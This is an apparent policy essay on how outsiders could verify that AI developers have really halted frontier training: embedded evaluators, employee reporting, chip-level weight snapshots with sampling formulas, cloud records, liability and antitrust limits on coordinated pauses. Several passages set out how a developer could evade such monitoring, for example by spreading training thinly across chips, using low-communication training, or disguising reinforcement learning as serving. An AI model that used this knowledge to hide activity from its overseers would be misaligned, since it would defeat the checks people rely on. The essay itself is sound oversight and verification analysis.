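Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the projects because nobody forced OpenAI to start them.

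### Could they confirm that a run had stopped?

METR's team at Anthropic could probably confirm that a particular run had stopped by looking at the schedule of jobs on the company's chips, checking the dates on saved copies of the model and talking to the engineers. Anthropic's delayed pretraining run would be a good first test, because METR is already inside the company and the public knows when the run is due to start.

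Ruling out a similar run under another name is much harder, because METR would need a complete list of Anthropic's chips and a reliable record of what each one was doing. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems when it assessed Anthropic's research speed, though that work began before the October terms.

METR might also be unable to publish its evidence, because Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to make public. METR could then announce that a run had stopped but not show how it knew. For a reader who trusts METR, that would still be much better than the company's word alone. In the same assessment, METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended heavily on redacted information.

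Evaluators have contradicted the company's own account. Brinsa reports that METR, after reading Anthropic's private figures on its research speed-up, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic could have vetoed that review under its older terms, but removed nothing.

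OpenAI's evaluators are in a weaker position to check a halt. METR is studying what OpenAI calls its largest RL run to date, which may or may not be the one OpenAI held back in August. METR could find out whether that run had stopped, but not whether OpenAI had moved the work to another run. Transluce's agreement forbids it from publishing results on internal-only models, so it could not publish anything about a model whose training had stopped before release. It will, however, give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

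Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a run had secretly resumed, OpenAI could refuse to attest to it, though Apollo could disclose the refusal. Apollo can also explain publicly what limited its work. If OpenAI attested that a run had stopped, a lie would be more embarrassing there than in a blog post. The attestation rule therefore makes detection harder but could raise the penalty for lying.

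Both companies' evaluators work too slowly to help much in checking a halt as short as OpenAI's in September, unless they can publish brief updates between reports. They could publish one dated sentence when a halt begins and another when it ends, without revealing anything about the model.

Evaluators also have to be independent enough for others to believe them. Anthropic says they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It is discussing arrangements in which METR and other nonprofits would use their own money, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs and the use of equipment and office space. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI had considered buying it, according to a report cited by Mowshowitz. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*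 (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to support evaluators, including with funding.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Employees can tell an evaluator about a secret training run if they feel free to talk. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

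The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. A company needs some confidentiality rules even when it has invited evaluators in, and an employee could break them while talking to an approved organisation. But if those rules are unclear, other employees may decide it is safer to say nothing.

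That could make a breach much harder to detect. Suppose 50 employees know that a company has secretly resumed training, and each has an independent 2% chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, it falls to 22%. Real chances aren't independent, because colleagues influence one another, but a small change in each person's willingness to talk can still greatly change the chance that anyone reports the breach.

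OpenAI prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns under its policy and recognises their right to report to government agencies, but METR is not a government agency. A written rule protecting truthful answers to an embedded evaluator's questions, even those that reveal confidential information, would let employees know what they could say. The company could still discipline someone who gave the same information to a competitor.

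### Records of chip use

Monitoring chips could provide evidence of a halt that does not depend on anyone speaking up. Training a large model takes so much computing that it is difficult to hide from someone who can see all of a company's chips. The time required is:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used)

A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply, would take about 58 days on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that capacity.

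Such a run also looks different from serving customers. In pretraining, thousands of chips work on one model and keep exchanging updates, often at full load for weeks. Chips that serve customers work in small groups that communicate little with each other, and their load rises and falls with demand. An inspector could often tell the two apart from network traffic and electricity use, without seeing the model or the data.

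Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which uses the chips in much the same way. Developers can also make pretraining less conspicuous. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models on separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, and got similar results.

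In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed inspecting the model's weights instead. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and an inspector could later pick a chip and ask the developer to prove which run had produced the weights in the snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large supply.

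Snapshots could also help inspectors detect RL, because a model's weights change during training but stay fixed while it serves customers. If an inspector found that the weights had changed on a chip supposedly serving a released model, the developer would have to explain why.

The inspector would not have to check every chip. If a hidden run uses a share f of all the chips and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding the run is:

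chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The table applies this to a developer with 500,000 chips and the same run of 10^26 operations, on the assumption that checking any chip used in the run would expose the run.

| Chips in the hidden run | Time to finish the run | Chips to check for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 58 days | 29 |
| 5,000 | 19 months | 299 |
| 500 | 16 years | 2,995 |

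A developer could make the run harder to find by using fewer chips, but the run would take far too long to be worth hiding. The check works only if the list of chips is complete and the developer can't tamper with the snapshots. It is also much less effective at catching small experiments. A company could honestly stop its largest run and continue improving its methods on a few hundred chips, and an inspector looking for large runs would miss that work.

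That gap could matter more than the large run. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. To enforce such a cap, an inspector would have to tell whether each chip was doing research or serving customers, which is harder than looking for one enormous run.

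*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If one method failed or a government defeated it, the others might still work. But Baker and colleagues found that many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against determined attackers, and warned that monitoring needs safeguards against abuse.

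A system for checking a single company's halt does not need to withstand a hostile government. Cloud companies already know how many chips a customer has rented, and can see some of the network traffic and power use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) suggested that these companies could keep records and help regulators verify how customers use large amounts of computing. However, cloud companies may not be impartial. Google, for example, rents out computing capacity and also develops its own frontier models, so it could gain from a rival's halt or from learning about the rival's training plans. An embedded evaluator could compare a cloud company's records with the developer's own, since it would be harder to falsify both sets consistently than to falsify one.

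### Legislation, pledges and liability

In November, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would, among other things, require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally (quoted by Lifland). If companies also had to file these assessments with a regulator, the regulator would have a dated record of every such run. A company that secretly started one during a halt would then be breaking the law as well as its promise. The regulator might still miss a resumed reinforcement learning run if the law did not count it as training a new model.

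Amodei would also require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who would check that its safety practices work as described. OpenAI could then no longer give evaluators less access than Anthropic does. The government would be able to block releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this power but expects arguments about individual cases because the science of assessing risk is still so poor. A government-ordered halt would be more believable than a voluntary one if the penalty for ignoring the order was large and someone could check the company's chips.

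The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Checking this rule would also require evaluators or records of internal use.

None of this is law yet, but companies including Anthropic pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November projects as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. If they do, the pledge allows very different levels of access, and outsiders can infer little from a company's signature about whether anyone could verify a halt.

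Existing liability law could make a false claim to have halted expensive, even without new legislation. If a model caused harm during a run that its developer had publicly claimed to have stopped, the developer would find it very hard to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care. Amodei wants existing liability to stay in place alongside any new rules, so that a company could not escape responsibility for an accident merely by complying with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability alone gives companies strong enough incentives.

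Anthropic also has public shareholders now. American securities law forbids false statements of fact that would matter to a reasonable investor, and shareholders can sue if a company made one knowingly or recklessly and they lost money as a result. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion falsely claims to have halted training, and its value drops by 3% when the truth comes out. If shareholders recover a twentieth of their losses, the company pays $1.5 billion, which is close to the $2 billion penalty assumed in the earlier examples.

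But investors may not lose money on learning that a company kept training. They could even welcome the news, since the next model would arrive sooner. The shareholders with the best claim might be those who sold because of the supposed halt. The law also treats promises more leniently than statements about the present. Companies have considerable protection for forecasts that come with proper warnings, so "we have stopped training" carries more legal risk than "we expect to resume in January".

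A developer that restarts without saying so may face little legal risk. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main antifraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading. Courts disagree about when a company must update a statement that was true when it was made. A company that truthfully announced a halt and quietly resumed three weeks later might therefore have a good defence. A law requiring developers to disclose the end of a halt within a few days would close that gap with little burden.

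### Halting together

Evaluators, chip records and liability mostly make a promise riskier to break, while coordination can make it cheaper to keep. In the earlier example, a one-month halt cost $60 million in wasted capacity and $225 million in late sales. Suppose $150 million of those sales would have gone to rivals with newer models. If the rivals also launch a month late, the company keeps that money, and its halt costs $135 million instead of $285 million. The company also keeps its lead, which may be worth much more.

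Each company then has to know whether the others have really stopped. If a rival secretly resumes training, a company that is still halted loses a day of lead for every day it fails to notice. OpenAI took 22 days to disclose that it had resumed training in October. A competitor that had halted in return and relied on OpenAI's announcements would have lost about a quarter of a three-month lead before finding out.

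Support for a joint pause or slowdown grew during the autumn. Siddiqui reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company could coordinate a voluntary one with its rivals, though agreement might be hard to reach. Jakub Pachocki, a leading OpenAI scientist, also supported voluntary pauses until the industry had common safety standards. More than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, directing their request to the US government, which could bind all the companies at once.

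Companies take a legal risk if they arrange a slowdown among themselves. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

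The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement. American antitrust law lets a company decide on its own to slow down, even if it expects its rivals to follow, and generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. An explicit agreement to delay new models would be much harder to defend. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for a ban on competitive bidding.

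A waiver would let companies agree on the length of a halt and how to check it. But it could also let them use safety as a pretext to delay products for profit or discuss prices. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a waiver in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know what the government considers acceptable, but private customers could still sue them, as the subscribers did in September.

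Public evidence could partly get around this problem. Cotra observes that companies find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information privately with competitors, so they learn about one another's work mainly from what each publishes. If an evaluator announced that one developer had stopped a particular run, rival developers could each decide whether to do the same without meeting to discuss it. They would lose some of the benefit of coordination, because none of them would have promised to follow.

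### Whether a domestic slowdown would be enough

Amodei does not want these arrangements to lead to a full pause. Besides his concern about authoritarian states, he argues that the technology will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". This is also a promise to halt, but it depends on what the company's leaders believe, which outsiders cannot check.

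He thinks extra time has become much more valuable. In 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, researchers could learn little about the dangers of capable models because the existing ones were too weak. He argues that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

Lifland doubts that researchers will be able to align superintelligent AI with high confidence within a year or two. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. He and Amodei therefore disagree largely about whether the safety work can be finished before the United States loses its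 lead.

The length of the slowdown also determines what kind of checking it needs. American evaluators and courts could do much of the checking for a short domestic halt. In a long international one, each government would want proof about data centres in a country it did not trust, where it could not expect employees to speak freely. Each government would have to rely much more on tracking chips and monitoring their use, the methods that still need the most development.
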